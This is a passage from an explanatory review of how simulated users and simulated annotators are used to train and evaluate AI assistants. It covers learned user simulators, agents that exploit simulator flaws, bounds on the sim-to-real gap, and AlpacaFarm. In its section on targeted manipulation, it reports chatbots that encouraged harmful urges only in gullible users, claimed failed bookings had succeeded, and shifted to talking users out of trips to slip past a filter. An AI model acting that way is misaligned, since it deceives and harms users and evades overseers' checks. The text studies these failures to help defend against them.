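and makes the assistant's replies more likely where A_i is positive and less likely where it is negative. With personas, all five conversations had the same one. Otherwise the assistant would have earned credit for meeting an easygoing user. One training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations.

### The test with people

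Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person chose a topic and worked with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. Both assistants answered every message side by side, the person picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from there. Counting a tie as half a win, the results were:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
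|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-played user, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Trained with learned user, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Trained with learned user, against trained with basic role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

Training on 100,000 conversations with a role-played user produced an assistant that people liked no better than the one the researchers had started with. Training with the learned user brought a modest gain, about 58 choices to 42. Participants often described the resulting assistant as personal and natural, though some found it too long. They tended to call the assistant trained with the role-played user thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

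The learned user began with a real person's message, while the basic role-played user wrote its own, so the learned user's realistic behavior may not explain the whole difference between the assistants. People never tried the assistants trained with the two intermediate partners, so the human test can't separate the effect of real opening messages from the effect of learned replies.

The choice of tasks probably also helped the learned user. Suh and colleagues chose writing because anyone can do it without revealing private information. But in a separate automated test, the learned user had its largest advantage over the basic role-played one in creative writing, and the two did not differ significantly in math or coding, so a human study of programming questions might have found no difference.

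### Openings, personas and larger simulators

That automated test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations that Suh and colleagues kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three language models that were not used in the training check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against the original |
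|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | |
| Basic role-played user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played user with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played user with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| The same, on a newer 32-billion-parameter model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Learned user | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Learned user, 32 billion parameters | 64.8% | 75.0% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

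The gap between assistants trained against the basic role-played user and those trained against the learned one is 7.9 points. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points, and a developer can use them without training a simulator. Personas added another 1.1 points, but in a direct comparison the assistants trained with and without them were practically tied.

Using a larger model to role-play users didn't make them significantly better training partners. Suh and colleagues suspect that a larger model writes more fluently but not more like a user. For learned users, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made almost no difference, but going to 32 billion clearly helped. Larger learned users also predicted real messages better, which fits the idea that they gave the assistant more realistic practice.

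WildBench somewhat favors the learned user because its conversations come from the same website as the simulator's training data. The margins of error reflect only the choice of test conversations. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant for each combination of simulator and assistant size, so nobody knows how much results would vary between training runs with the same simulator. The four simulators did rank in the same order with an even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, which is reassuring. We don't know whether that order would hold for an assistant hundreds of times larger, which may already handle vague users well.

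The last row of the table appears in an appendix of the paper but deserves more attention. To train this assistant, the researchers cut real conversations off after a user's message and had the assistant write the next reply for the same judges to score, without any simulated person. Like carrying capacity for Artificial Anasazi, this is a simpler method that the simulation should beat. On WildBench, the learned user of the same 14-billion-parameter size did not beat it, with a score of 49.3 to 50.7 in their direct comparison.

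Suh and colleagues reply that WildBench suits the simpler method because it tests a single reply in an existing conversation, the task that assistant practiced. They argue that a simulator should help with skills whose benefits appear later in a conversation, such as asking a clarifying question. This is a fair point, and in full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the learned user did score 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. But people never tried the assistant trained without a simulator. So far, there is stronger evidence that real conversations make good training material than that training requires a simulated user learned from them.

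### Switching partners

Those conversations came from a test in which Suh and colleagues paired every trained assistant with every simulated user. The judges used in training scored the results, which are given here out of 100. The test also included a second learned user, which was trained on later WildChat conversations with newer chatbots and had not been used to train any assistant.

| Tested with | Original | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with learned user |
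|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-played, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-played user scored 88.5 with that same user and 72.9 with the learned user. Developers who tested it only with the role-played user, as earlier work usually did with training partners, would have thought it practically as good as the assistant trained with the learned user, which scored 88.7.

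Not all of the 15.6-point drop is a failure of training. The learned user is a harder partner for everybody, and even the original assistant scored 7.6 points lower with it. It is more informative to compare what each assistant gained from training:

basic role-play: 88.5 − 68.5 = 20.0 with its own partner, 72.9 − 60.9 = 12.0 with the learned user

learned user: 82.5 − 60.9 = 21.6 with its own partner, 88.7 − 68.5 = 20.2 with the basic role-played user.

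The assistant trained against the role-played user lost 8 points, or 40 percent of its gain, when tested with the learned user. The assistant trained against the learned user kept nearly all of its gain when tested with the role-played user. If the learned user behaved exactly like real people, the 8-point loss would measure how much the first assistant had gained by exploiting the role-played user's differences from real people.

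It doesn't, and the test with people suggests that the true figure is higher. In the table, the assistant trained with basic role-play was still 12 points better than the original when it talked to the learned user, but people saw no improvement. Some of this difference may arise because people tested the assistant on writing tasks, while the table covers every kind of conversation. But the language models judging the answers also stayed the same when the simulated user changed. If training had taught the assistant to write the thorough, neatly structured answers that these models rate highly, its score would stay high whichever user it talked to.

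Suh and colleagues suggest that cross-simulator tests can substitute for tests with people. Their test identified the assistant that people preferred, but a developer relying on it would also have released the other assistant, believing it was a clear improvement on the original. The test would be stricter if it changed the judges as well as the simulated partner.

The choice of second simulator matters too. The first assistant's 20-point gain shrank by 3.3 points when the basic role-played user was replaced with the one with personas, but by 8 points with the learned user. The two learned users were trained with the same method on data from the same website, so good results with both may reflect shared flaws.

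### A poor customer and a good training partner

On τ-bench, learned users have looked much less impressive. Zhou and colleagues compared OSim with other simulators there, using the User-Sim Index and the error in the agent's success rates (the calibration error):

| Simulated customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.1 | 11.9 |
| OSim-8B | 75.4 | 25.5 |
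| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 14.0 |
| People compared with one another | 92.7 | 8.1 |

On the index, UserLM-8B scores well below DeepSeek prompted to play a user. Yet Suh and colleagues built a learned user in much the same way, and it worked better for training assistants than any role-played user they tried.

The results are compatible because the simulated users have different jobs. Someone asking a chatbot for a poem can change their mind halfway, but a τ-bench customer has to follow a script exactly, or the conversation won't leave the database in the one correct state. Suh and colleagues expect their learned user to do badly on τ-bench too, since it was trained only on conversations paired with short goals, while a τ-bench customer may need to follow thousands of words of instructions.

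A simulator's mistakes also do different damage in the two jobs. By the standards of Gul and colleagues, only 14.1 percent of conversations with Suh and colleagues' learned user are valid, mostly because it leaves out parts of its goal, repeats itself or stops at the wrong moment. (They seem to have had it write its own opening messages, which it didn't do in training.) Suppose that a fraction v of a simulator's conversations are usable, that an assistant succeeds in a share s of those, and that it fails in all the others. Its measured success rate is then

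v × s.

If v is 0.6, an assistant that should score 80 percent gets 48, and one that should score 70 gets 42. These scores are far too low to serve as estimates of the success rate, but they put the assistants in the right order, and reinforcement learning only requires a signal of which behavior works better. Over 100,000 conversations, random mistakes largely average out, provided they don't depend on what the assistant does. But more conversations don't help if the role-played user never writes a confusing message, because the assistant still gets no practice with such messages.

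This may explain why a clumsy simulator made a good training partner, though no experiment has tested it directly. It also means a simulator can be useful for training without being realistic. A simulated user more confused than any real person might teach an assistant to ask good questions, but the assistant's success rate with that user would be badly misleading.

No single score can rank simulators for every use. HumanLM-Opinion matched the best general models on coverage of coding behavior, but Gul and colleagues found only 0.2 percent of its conversations valid. OSim-8B nearly equals DeepSeek on the User-Sim Index, but its calibration error is more than twice as large. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely their simulators' messages resembled real ones. Closer matches in meaning, message length and when the simulator stopped were broadly associated with better assistants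 after training, but closer matches in word length and capitalization were not.

Judging a simulator by the assistant it produces avoids guessing which of these measures matters, but it is expensive. Each training run took about 600 hours of processor time on specialized chips, and paying participants added to the cost. The result also depends on the judges, the assistant and the amount of training, as well as the simulator. Suh and colleagues point out that as the assistant changes, it can steer conversations into situations where their learned user has no real examples to draw on. They suggest starting simulated conversations from the middle of real ones and running them for only a few turns, or collecting new conversations with the changed assistant and retraining the simulator on them.

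## Agents that learn to exploit their simulated user

If a simulated user's mistakes bring an assistant high rewards, training makes those mistakes more common. This seems to have happened in an experiment in *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

### A predictable user and a varied one

Zeng and colleagues built practice tasks for customer service agents, such as booking a business trip within a company's travel rules. They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on some of these tasks. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user for both copies, but at a different *temperature* for each. Temperature controls how much a language model's output varies.

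Zeng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for one agent's simulated user and 1 for the other's. Temperature changes how likely a language model is to choose each possible next word fragment. If one fragment is r times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. Suppose a simulated user at temperature 1 starts its answer with "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent, which makes "yes" 1.5 times as likely. At temperature 0.1, "yes" is 1.5^10 ≈ 58 times as likely, so the user starts with "yes" 98 percent of the time.

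The agent trained with the predictable user earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner. It also kept its high scores on τ²-bench when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers. When GPT-4.1 played them, its score on retail tasks peaked around training steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the varied user earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or rose, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

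The agent gained points for changes that brought a database closer to the correct final state, and lost points for breaking a rule. The simulated user couldn't award points, so the agent could exploit it only through their conversation. Zeng and colleagues suggest that some phrasings drew extra hints or more favorable answers from DeepSeek. This would explain the scores, though those phrasings can't be identified from the scores alone.

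GPT-4.1 is a language model too, so the experiment shows overfitting to one simulator but doesn't measure how well either agent would do with people. It also casts some doubt on the study's main result. Training raised the best LOGIGEN agent's score on τ²-bench from 40.7 to 79.5 percent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customers in both training and that test. GPT-5's comparison score of 80.0 percent comes from a test in which GPT-4.1 simulated the customers. The advantage of a familiar simulator may be small, though, because Zeng and colleagues trained their best agent with the varied user.

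### How training enlarges a small error

Let x be a situation, meaning a conversation so far together with the agent's next reply. Let d_π(x) be how often policy π reaches x, and let r_sim(x) and r_real(x) be the average rewards there with simulated and real users. The sim-to-real gap for the policy is

gap(π) = Σ_x d_π(x) × (r_sim(x) − r_real(x)).

If the simulator stays fixed, training can't change the errors in the brackets. It changes d_π(x), which is how much each error counts.

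Suppose an agent offers customers store credit instead of a refund and earns a point for each acceptance. With one particular phrasing, 95 percent of simulated customers accept, but only 40 percent of real ones would. With any other phrasing, 60 percent of both accept. The untrained agent uses the special phrasing in 1 percent of conversations, and the trained agent always uses it:

| | Simulated customers accept | Real customers accept | Gap |
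|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.35% | 59.80% | 0.55 points |
| After training | 95% | 40% | 55 points |

A developer who validates the simulator with the untrained agent will almost certainly miss the problem. For a gap of 0.55 points to equal two standard errors, the developer would need over 60,000 simulated conversations and as many real ones.

Training raises simulated acceptance by 34.65 points and lowers real acceptance by 19.8. Simulator exploitation is the difference between the two changes,

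34.65 − (−19.8) = 54.45 points,

which is also the gap after training minus the gap before. It is larger than the whole simulated gain because the agent got worse with real customers.

An agent can learn to exploit a simulator even when the simulator has no overall bias. Suppose the agent can choose from 100 phrasings, each of which works on half of real customers. The simulator's error for each phrasing is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If validation uses an agent that picks all the phrasings equally often, it will show almost no gap between simulated and real acceptance. But training favors the phrasing with the highest simulated acceptance, and the largest of the 100 errors is about 25 points on average. The trained agent therefore scores about 75 percent in simulation and 50 percent with real customers.

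### A limit on the gap

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, show how large the gap can become. Let d_data(x) be how often situation x occurs in the validation data, and let e(x) be the simulator's error there, r_sim(x) − r_real(x). Let κ be the largest value of d_π(x) / d_data(x) over all situations. Then

|gap(π)| ≤ Σ d_π(x) |e(x)|

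= Σ (d_π(x) / d_data(x)) × d_data(x) |e(x)|

≤ κ × Σ d_data(x) |e(x)|.

The last sum is the average absolute error in the validation data. In the store-credit example, training makes one phrasing 100 times as common, so κ is 100 and the limit is 100 × 0.55 = 55 points, which is exactly the gap that occurs. The limit is often much looser. With the 100 phrasings, the average absolute error is about 8 points and κ is again 100, which gives a useless limit of about 800 points.

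If the trained policy does something that never occurs in the validation data, κ is infinite and there is no limit. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* describes an extreme case of this.

A 2026 audit tested simulators learned from 10,000 recorded moments of a robot walking, none of which was a fall. The simulators were accurate on held-out recordings. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes when tested in them, but in all 80 episodes when tested in a conventional physics simulation. A user simulator learned from conversations with a courteous assistant has a similar gap, because those conversations contain no examples of how people react to a pushy one.

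Almost every long reply in a conversation is new, so a developer has to group replies into kinds, such as "offers store credit", before calculating κ. The limit then holds only if the simulator's error is about the same for all replies of one kind. Even a rough count is useful, because it requires no new human data and can show where to look for exploitation, such as in a kind of reply that has become 100 times as common.

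### Longer conversations

Changes in how likely an agent is to make each choice multiply over a conversation. If training makes an agent twice as likely to make a certain choice at each of ten turns, the whole sequence becomes 2^10 = 1,024 times as common. A sequence too rare to appear in the validation data can therefore become routine without a dramatic change at any single turn.

The simulator's errors also build up, because one unrealistic reply changes the rest of the conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove that over H turns

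|gap(π)| ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) × δ_i, with i running from 0 to H − 1.

This is a different Wang from the one whose simulators learned to seem more human than people. R_max is the largest reward available at one turn, and δ_i measures how differently real and simulated users respond at turn i. Each δ_i is multiplied by H − i because an error at turn i can affect every reward from then on. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is δ × H(H + 1)/2, or 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten.

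Wang and colleagues conclude that errors grow with the square of the conversation's length. This is a worst case that assumes a reward at every turn, but in their experiments the agent receives one reward at the end. The same reasoning then gives an upper bound of R_max × Σ δ_i, which only doubles when the conversation doubles in length.

A developer also can't get δ_i from old validation data, because δ_i is an average over the conversations that real users would have with the trained policy, and those conversations haven't happened yet.

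### Booking flights by voice in 2005

Developers of spoken dialogue systems knew about this problem long before language models could play users. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, started with 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four travel-booking programs. They used the recordings to build three simulated users:

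- The *bigram* user chose each reply by how often people had given it after the program's last action.
- The *Levin* user was limited to selected pairs of program action and reply.
- The *Pietquin* user also had a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

A booking policy was trained against each simulated user for 100,000 conversations. The policy had to find out and confirm a flight's origin, destination, date and time. In training, it earned 20 points for finishing and lost 1 point per action. In testing, it earned 25 points for each item it found out and 25 more for each one it confirmed, and it still lost 1 point per action.

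The policy trained with the bigram user scored 129.9 with that user. This looked like a clear improvement over the best of the four hand-written programs, which had scored 108.2 with people, but the same policy scored only 62.9 with the Pietquin user. By contrast, the policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin users did well even with simulated users they weren't trained with. Similarly, the assistant trained with a learned user later kept its gain when tested with a role-played user.

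The failing policy had learned to repeat back what it had heard, such as "flying to London", without asking anything. The bigram user tended to answer anyway, since people in the recordings had replied to turns that contained such remarks. They probably did so because many of those turns also contained a question. The Pietquin user often stayed silent, as a person might, so the policy wasted many turns.

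All three policies also began by asking for all four items at once, and on average they requested over 90 percent of the missing items at each point, compared with 24 to 43 percent for the hand-written programs. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to be misunderstood more often or hang up when asked for so much at once. None of the simulated users had these problems, so the policies looked good even when the simulator was switched.

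Schatzmann and colleagues therefore tried a check that used only real conversations. For each of 643 recordings, they measured how closely the program's actions agreed with a learned policy, then tested whether closer agreement went with higher scores. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy, which matches the other evidence that the bigram policy was the worst. But none of the recorded programs had used a strategy like the learned ones, so the recordings provided little evidence about asking for everything at once.

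### Finding the 2 percent who can be manipulated

A policy can also exploit a few simulated users while treating the rest well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the user tells a therapist chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training.

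Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in their backgrounds, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. It also targeted susceptible users when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

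A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from susceptible users and −1 from everyone else, while good advice earns the opposite. A chatbot that can't tell users apart averages −0.96 for encouragement and 0.96 for good advice, so it learns to give good advice. One that can tell them apart averages 1.00 by encouraging susceptible users and giving everyone else good advice. Reinforcement learning can find this strategy even though it raises the average reward by only 0.04.

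The chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, so these ordinary safety tests did not reveal the change. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data.

Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it had a side effect in a setting where the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

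### Is the flaw in the simulator or in people?

None of the users in these experiments was real, so the chatbots may have exploited something that people don't do. Let A_sim be the approval a policy gets from simulated users, A_real the approval it would get from people, and B how much it benefits them, all on the same scale. Then

A_sim − B = (A_sim − A_real) + (A_real − B).

The first bracket is the simulator's error, which is the only source of simulator exploitation. The second is how much people approve of things that don't help them.

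When an agent claims to have booked a ticket but the booking tool failed, the inflated rating comes almost entirely from the gap between real users' approval and actual success. Neither a simulated user nor a real one can see that the tool has failed, so both have reason to be pleased. If 90 percent of each group approve and nobody has a ticket, the simulator's error is zero, but real users' approval exceeds the success rate by 90 percentage points. The simulator would pass a validation test against real ratings, and training with it would still teach the agent to claim false bookings.

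A third setting probably does depend on a simulator flaw. Simulated users ask whether to try something harmful, and those who try it have a good experience and rate the chatbot highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

The therapy setting is harder to judge. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of people would reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear, and their experiment suggests that this is enough for a chatbot to learn to exploit them. This seems right, though it leaves open how often real users would reveal their susceptibility to a chatbot. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions, so real people can be exploited too, at least in lower-stakes settings.

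Developers need to know whether real people share the flaw that a policy exploits, because a more realistic simulator reduces the exploitation only if they don't. If they do, it will teach the policy to take advantage of them more accurately. The remedy in that case is to reward the outcome instead of the user's approval, for example by checking whether the booking exists.

### Using more varied or more realistic users

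Zeng and colleagues recommend varying the simulated user, and their experiment supports this. In the store-credit example, suppose an agent trains with several simulators, only one of which accepts the special phrasing 95 percent of the time, while the others accept it 40 percent of the time, as people do. With two simulators, the phrasing's average acceptance rate is 67.5 percent, still higher than the 60 percent for other phrasings. With three, the average falls to 58.3 percent, and other phrasings work better. Variety therefore helps if most of the simulators lack the flaw.

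In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (2026), Yu, Tomlin and colleagues describe *simulator collapse*, in which a language model playing users falls back on a few typical behaviors and a policy trained against it learns narrow strategies that exploit them. They report that such policies transfer poorly to other simulators and to real users. Raising the simulator's sampling temperature adds only limited variety, since it can't produce reactions that the model hardly ever gives.

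Using several different models should work better, but Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators behave similarly. A policy might also learn to recognize each simulator by its writing style and exploit each one separately, as the therapy chatbot singled out susceptible users.

Another approach is to make a single simulated user more realistic. Wang and colleagues trained a small assistant to edit documents and help with math problems, using different kinds of practice:

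| Training | Document editing | Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversations, no simulated user | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Role-played user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The editing score measures how closely the wording of the final document matches the intended one. Practice with the role-played user made the assistant worse at editing than no training at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simulated users who accepted bad work or gave away the answer. The drop disappeared with the calibrated user, which they trained on example conversations, but its advantage in editing over training without any simulated user is within the margin of error. The example conversations also came from a larger language model playing the user, so the experiment doesn't show that calibrating to people would have the same effect.

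*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user trained on human conversations and further trained on 13 patterns of realistic behavior. In eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held when each of nine models they had not trained with played the user in the test. This cross-simulator test is much broader than the one Zeng and colleagues ran, but all nine simulated users were models and may share flaws.

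### Keeping the policy close to familiar behavior

A developer can also limit κ directly by penalizing the policy for moving away from its original behavior. A common penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's. The policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty chooses each option with a probability proportional to

π_0(x) × exp(r_sim(x) / β),

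where π_0(x) is the original probability. For the store-credit phrasing, π_0 is 0.01 and the simulated reward is 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the alternatives:

| β | Use of the phrasing after training | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92% | 50 points |
| 0.1 | 25% | 14 points |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 3 points |

The penalty has the same effect on an equally rare phrasing that really persuades 95 percent of customers. It limits both exploitation and real improvement, so a developer can't choose a good β without some idea of how wrong the simulator is. Zeng and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their main training runs.

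### Changing the simulator as the policy changes

If the simulator stays fixed, the policy has all of training to find the simulator's flaws. Gul and colleagues faced a similar problem when their simulator learned to fool a fixed judge of naturalness. Regularly retraining the judge stopped the crudest trick.

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the idea to the simulated user. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, reads conversations and statistics while the policy trains. The agent can rewrite the user's instructions, change the reward, or restart the run. It can also edit a second simulated user that follows explicit rules, such as when to reveal a particular detail. The program uses this rule-based user with probability ε and a language model otherwise, and the agent can also adjust ε. The resulting policies scored about 15 percent higher overall on the benchmarks than those from the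 strongest earlier method.

This setup is good at verification, because the coding agent can fix errors that show up in a transcript. If the simulated user reveals something it was instructed to hide, the agent can notice and add a rule against it. But a transcript of a simulated conversation can't show that real customers would accept the store-credit offer only 40 percent of the time. Higher benchmark scores don't show that the revised users are more like people either, because the benchmark users are also simulated.

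According to Cai and colleagues, Yu and colleagues train the simulated user together with the policy to keep the policy from overfitting to one fixed user behavior. But unless the training includes new human data, the simulated user can become harder to exploit without becoming more realistic.

### Searching for the worst error

Dann and colleagues propose building the simulator with exploitation in mind. Their goal is to find the simulator M̂ that achieves

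min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where V_π(M) is the value of policy π in the real world and V_π(M̂) is its value in the simulator. This is a *minimax* problem, because the simulator minimizes the largest gap that any policy can find. In practice, the method repeats a cycle:

1. A critic learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, which shows where the simulator is wrong.
2. An exploring policy earns reward for reaching situations where the error is large.
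3. The program collects real outcomes in those situations and retrains the simulator on them.

The tests used simulated machines such as pendulums and robot arms, with a standard physics program standing in for the real world. In five environments, the method reduced prediction errors in the most sensitive situations by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. For the pendulum, the average error rose by more than a third while the error in sensitive situations fell by more than half, so a developer who compared only average accuracy would have picked the worse simulator for training.

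In a separate test, they trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. Policies trained in the minimax simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, while those trained in ordinary simulators failed in three.

The method would be hard to use with people. Each simulator in that last test needed a million steps of real experience. Some of the experiments also let the program choose any situation and observe what followed, but developers can't return a customer to the same mood to try another reply. The exploring policy would also steer toward the conversations that developers understand least, which could harm people in a setting like therapy. A smaller version seems feasible. Developers could look for replies that different simulators react to very differently, then show those replies to paid testers.

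### Checking with people during training

The most direct remedy is to test a partly trained policy with people, and the gap formula shows that this can be cheap. The store-credit error was nearly impossible to detect before training, but once the agent uses the phrasing in every conversation, 20 real conversations are enough to detect it. The simulator predicts 19 acceptances, whereas about 8 people will accept. At just over $5 per human conversation, the price Dou and colleagues reported, this check costs about $100.

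It matters when developers test a policy because it can learn useful skills and exploits in the same run. The LOGIGEN agent's retail score with GPT-4.1 improved for hundreds of steps before it fell, so a developer who tested only the final version would have missed a better one. A sensible plan would be to test saved versions regularly with a simulator kept out of training, then bring in people when scores with that simulator stop rising but the training reward still rises. Zeng and colleagues, Williams and colleagues, and Schatzmann and colleagues did not test their policies with people, so we can't tell from their experiments how well this plan would work.

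Small checks can catch large failures but are unreliable for choosing between similar versions. To detect a 5-point difference between two versions that succeed about half the time, a developer needs roughly 800 conversations with each, which costs more than $4,000 per version. With only 100 conversations each, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will appear nearly 8 points better than it is, so the final estimate should come from new participants.

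Human ratings also won't reveal a false booking, because raters can't see the failed tool call. They may miss targeted manipulation too. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 will include two of them on average, but about 13 percent of such samples will include none. Developers can test for targeting without putting susceptible people at risk by giving the policy the same message with different descriptions of the user and comparing its replies, as Williams and colleagues did.

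## AlpacaFarm and the simulated annotators that replace human raters

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about which toys to buy, so developers usually train assistants on paid raters' choices between pairs of answers. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developer trains a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score R such that

P(rater picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_2 − R_1))

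fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73 percent of the time. These scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid about $3,000 for human ratings on 10,000 requests, and $242 for each additional model that people evaluated. They built simulated annotators so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply, then use the best method with real raters.

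### Thirteen annotators and random noise

The simulation had 13 annotators, all OpenAI models with different prompts. Two had instructions to prefer long or short answers. Dubois and colleagues shuffled the order of the two answers because the models tended to pick whichever came first. For training, they also reversed 25 percent of the choices at random to imitate the inconsistency of real raters.

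Before these reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for another person. A thousand simulated choices cost $12 without the reversals and $6 with them, while a thousand human choices cost $300.

Dubois and colleagues then checked whether the simulation ranked training methods correctly. They trained and evaluated models with simulated choices, did the same with human choices, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98, but this included some very easy comparisons. People preferred GPT-4's answers to those of a reference model 70 percent of the time, and those of an untrained LLaMA model only 7 percent of the time. The correlation was 0.94 among the methods that Dubois and colleagues had trained themselves, whose win rates with people ranged from 38 to 55 percent. This is better evidence,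 but from only a handful of methods. The best settings carried over less well. For the reinforcement learning method PPO, the best penalty for moving away from the original model was ten times larger with human choices than with simulated ones.

### Why the noise mattered

When Dubois and colleagues trained assistants on human choices, people liked the results more at first and then less, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. This pattern, called *overoptimization*, also appeared with simulated annotators when 25 percent of their choices were reversed. With a single GPT-4 annotator, which almost always repeated its own choices, the win rate never fell. A researcher relying on that annotator would have trained for much too long and chosen the wrong method.

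The reversals matter because they make the reward model less accurate. If an annotator would pick an answer with probability p, reversing a quarter of the choices changes this to

0.25 + 0.5p.

The reversals leave every preference half as far from 50 percent, so it takes at least four times as many choices to measure it equally well. A reward model trained on 10,000 choices with reversals gets no more information than one trained on 2,500 without them. Its scores contain larger errors, and reinforcement learning favors answers whose scores are too high.

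The reversals also lower the expected agreement with the human majority from 65 to 57.5 percent, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have removed them. An annotator that always picked the majority's choice would score even higher, but a reward model trained on its choices would be unrealistically accurate, and the simulation would not show the problem that researchers wanted to study.

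Using 13 different annotators without reversals did not produce overoptimization, so random inconsistency mattered more than variety. However, Dubois and colleagues had tried several reversal rates and kept the lowest one that produced overoptimization. Because they calibrated the rate this way, the match with human data is fairly weak evidence. Real disagreement is also partly systematic. Some people consistently like long answers, and collecting more ratings doesn't average out such differences.

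### A realistic simulator that trained a poor assistant

Dubois and colleagues also had people judge assistants trained with PPO on different sources of choices. The win rates are against the same reference model:

| Source of the training choices | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with reversals | 43% |
| One GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| People | 55% |

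With the 13 simulated annotators as judges, the assistant in the second row improved from 36.7 to 46.8 percent, but human judges saw no improvement. By the definition used for the store-credit example, simulator exploitation was about 11 points, a simulated gain of 10 plus a human loss of 1.

The noisy annotators were therefore good for studying training methods but bad for training an assistant to release, and the reverse was true of the consistent GPT-4 annotator. Neither did as well as real raters, although the comparison somewhat favors the real raters because people from the same small pool made the choices used for training and judged the results.

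### Can a model replace a rater?

AlpacaFarm's 65 percent looks good only when compared with the human figure of 66 percent. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The model and at least three people rate the same items, usually 50 to 100.

1. Leave one person out.
2. For each item, measure how well the model matches the remaining people, and how well the person left out matches them.
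3. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when it replaces crowd workers and 0.2 when it replaces experts.
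5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each pick the better answer in 100 pairs, and ε is 0.1. On 8 pairs, all three agree and the model picks the other answer, so each person beats the model there. On 14 pairs, Ana disagrees with the other two and the model sides with them, so the model beats Ana. It beats Cleo in the same way on 10 pairs and Ben on 4. Everything else is a tie. For Ana, the test statistic is

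t = (ρ_person − ρ_model − ε) / standard error = (0.86 − 0.92 − 0.10) / 0.047 ≈ −3.4.

| Left out | ρ_model | ρ_person | p-value | Model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Cleo | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.003 | Yes |
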